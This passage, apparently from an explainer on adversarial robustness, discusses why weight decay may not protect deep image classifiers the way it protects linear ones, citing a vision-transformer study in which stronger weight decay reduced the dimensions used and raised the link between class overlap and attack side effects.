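Weight decay may not have the same effect in a deep network either. On raw pixels, an L2 penalty keeps a linear boundary from tilting because it measures the weights in the same units as the attacker's changes. In a deep network, most weights connect one hidden layer to the next, so a penalty on them has no such simple relation to distances between images. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay in a vision transformer without a narrow layer, the number of dimensions it effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the class overlaps and the side effects of attacks rose from 0.14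 to 0.79. They warn that weight decay may create the kind of interference that attackers exploit.
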